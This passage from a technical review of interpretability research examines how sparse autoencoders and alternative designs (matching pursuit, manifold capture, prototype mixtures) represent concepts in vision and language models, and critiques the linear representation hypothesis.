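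The test suits matching pursuit because the data have exactly the structure that Costa and colleagues designed the method for. The test also has no more concepts than dimensions, so it doesn't cover superposition.

On real activations from CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labels, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs at similar sparsity. Each step lowers the squared error by $(r \cdot v_i)^2$, so allowing more features after training never makes the reconstruction worse, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse if $k$ changes. When Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's vectors for both photographs and captions, most features of the standard designs responded to only one of the two, while matching pursuit found many more that responded to both.

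An encoder that can correct itself at every step should reconstruct better whatever the structure of the data, so better reconstruction isn't evidence that the models store concepts in hierarchies. A similar worry led Bricken and colleagues to prefer a one-pass encoder. The features shared between photographs and captions are more interesting, but counting them doesn't show that CLIP uses them.

### Curved families of concepts

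The days of the week form a cycle, and language models arrange them roughly in a circle. Bhalla and colleagues call such a curved, low-dimensional family a manifold, and asked how an SAE describes one. If the family lies in a flat space of $k$ dimensions, the SAE captures it when a fixed set $S$ of at most $k$ features reconstructs every member:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, v_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the family}.$$

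The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different stretches of the curve. In a clean version called shattering, each stretch has its own feature, so Monday and Thursday activate different features. In dilution, many features overlap on each stretch, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

They prove that capture follows if three conditions hold. Some set of $k$ features must span exactly the right space, the reconstruction error must be small, and the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle, where $k = 2$, the limit is 1/3. A single pair of nearly identical or nearly opposite features breaks the last condition, and Fel and colleagues found nearly opposite pairs in DINOv2, such as white and black shirts. The proof also assumes an idealised encoder that searches for the best features, which ordinary SAEs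 don't have.

Feature strengths in ordinary SAEs also can't be negative, a constraint the definition leaves out. Two features can therefore reconstruct only a wedge of a circle centred on the bias, and the full circle needs at least three.

To test the theory, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and varied $k$ from 3 to 25. The SAEs captured the shapes best at about $k = 4$ and did worse at lower and higher values. One would expect the best $k$ to be higher, because the shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average and describing four of them therefore takes about ten numbers. The features formed the clearest groups, one for each shape, at a $k$ of 8 to 16.

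All the tests on a real model used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts varied one quantity at a time, such as "They are {age} years old". When the activations were plotted, days formed a circle, years formed a spiral, and temperatures and ages each formed a line. Colours, written as hexadecimal codes, formed a curved surface. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's predictions smoothly, for instance from one day to the next, so the model uses the shapes. However, prompts that differ in only one respect make a shape easier to see than it would be in ordinary text.

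They then trained SAEs of five standard designs and measured how much of each shape a limited number of features could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving as features were added well beyond the shape's number of dimensions, although non-negative strengths would require only one extra feature. The SAEs had therefore diluted the shapes. For the years, some features became active every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade.

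Splitting a curve among several features could explain several problems from earlier sections. A feature for one stretch of a curve has no clear meaning without its neighbours, and strengthening it pushes the activation off the curve. Two training runs can also divide the same curve at different points. Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs agreed closely on positions along a given shape even though their individual features differed. Gerasimov and colleagues similarly found that features were unstable while the subspaces containing them were stable.

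Recovering a shape means finding the features that belong to it. Grouping features by similar direction is unreliable, because features for neighbouring parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used the Ising model from physics, which estimates whether two features are active together more or less often than the other features would explain. This recovered groups of features for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected group for measurement error in scientific writing. They call the approach a workaround, because features that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

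### Mixtures of prototypes in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues propose a different geometry for images. In their view, a patch's activation is the sum of a few mixtures, each blending prototypes of one kind. A patch of a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals that is mostly rabbit, a mixture of colours that is mostly brown and a mixture of textures that is mostly fluffy:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_j z_{ij}\, a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1.$$

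Here $a_{ij}$ is prototype $j$ of kind $i$, and $S$ is the small set of kinds in use. A concept is then a bounded region around a prototype instead of an unbounded direction. Steering would mean moving towards the prototype and stopping there, which might avoid the damage that very strong edits cause.

The theoretical argument for the proposal comes from attention. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one from each position, with positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then adds the heads' outputs, which gives a sum of mixtures. But this is true of every standard transformer, even one with random weights. The vectors in each average also come from the current image, whereas the proposal requires prototypes that stay the same across images. DINOv2's training supports the proposal more specifically because it compares images with 128,000 learned prototypes.

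The measurements are suggestive at best, and Fel and colleagues themselves call them "compatible evidence, not proof":

- The learned directions are more similar to one another than random ones, which conflicts with near-perpendicular concepts. However, this SAE had to build its directions from averages of real activations, and that constraint alone makes them more similar.
- Ten prototypes per image reconstruct its patches about as well as the SAE does. These prototypes are fitted separately to each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all of them. Mixtures of ten points vary in at most nine directions, so the result mainly confirms that the patches of one image are alike.
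- A straight line between two activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. This is awkward for the proposal, because a sum of such mixtures is convex: the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. The finding fits only if real activations fill a small part of the allowed region, or if different patches use different kinds of prototype.

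### How much of the linear picture survives

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can answer that single directions work often enough to be useful. Costa and colleagues, although critical of the hypothesis, cite many concepts that researchers have found as directions, from lighting and facial features in image models to refusal in language models. The image edits and protein matches discussed earlier are further examples. The linear probes that outperformed SAE features also support this view, because each reads a single direction.

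Bhalla and colleagues defend SAEs by arguing that if the reconstruction is good, the features must together preserve the shape of the activations, so a dictionary can still be useful when concepts are curved. They cite practical uses such as finding candidate biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

Matching pursuit, sums of manifolds and sums of prototype mixtures all keep the linear picture's assumption that an activation is a sum of parts. They drop the assumption that each part is one direction, or that an encoder can extract every part in a single step. One direction is a good description of many concepts that are simply present or absent, but not of quantities that vary continuously or in a cycle.

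Such quantities also occur in text, which provides the clearest evidence for curved shapes that affect a model's output, so work on language models was making the same simplification. The simplification may fit poorly more often in images, because every patch has a position, a depth and a brightness. The curve detectors that Gorton found, each for a different orientation, look like a tiling of one angle, though nobody has tested them with the definitions of Bhalla and colleagues.

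The question is mostly open for biological models. Bhalla and colleagues cite a study that found hierarchical structure in a genomic model, but ran no such test themselves. Simon and Zou's features for every third glycine in collagen resemble the features that recur every ten years in Llama. A direct test would collect the activations of residues along many helices, check whether they form a spiral, and count the SAE features needed to reconstruct it.
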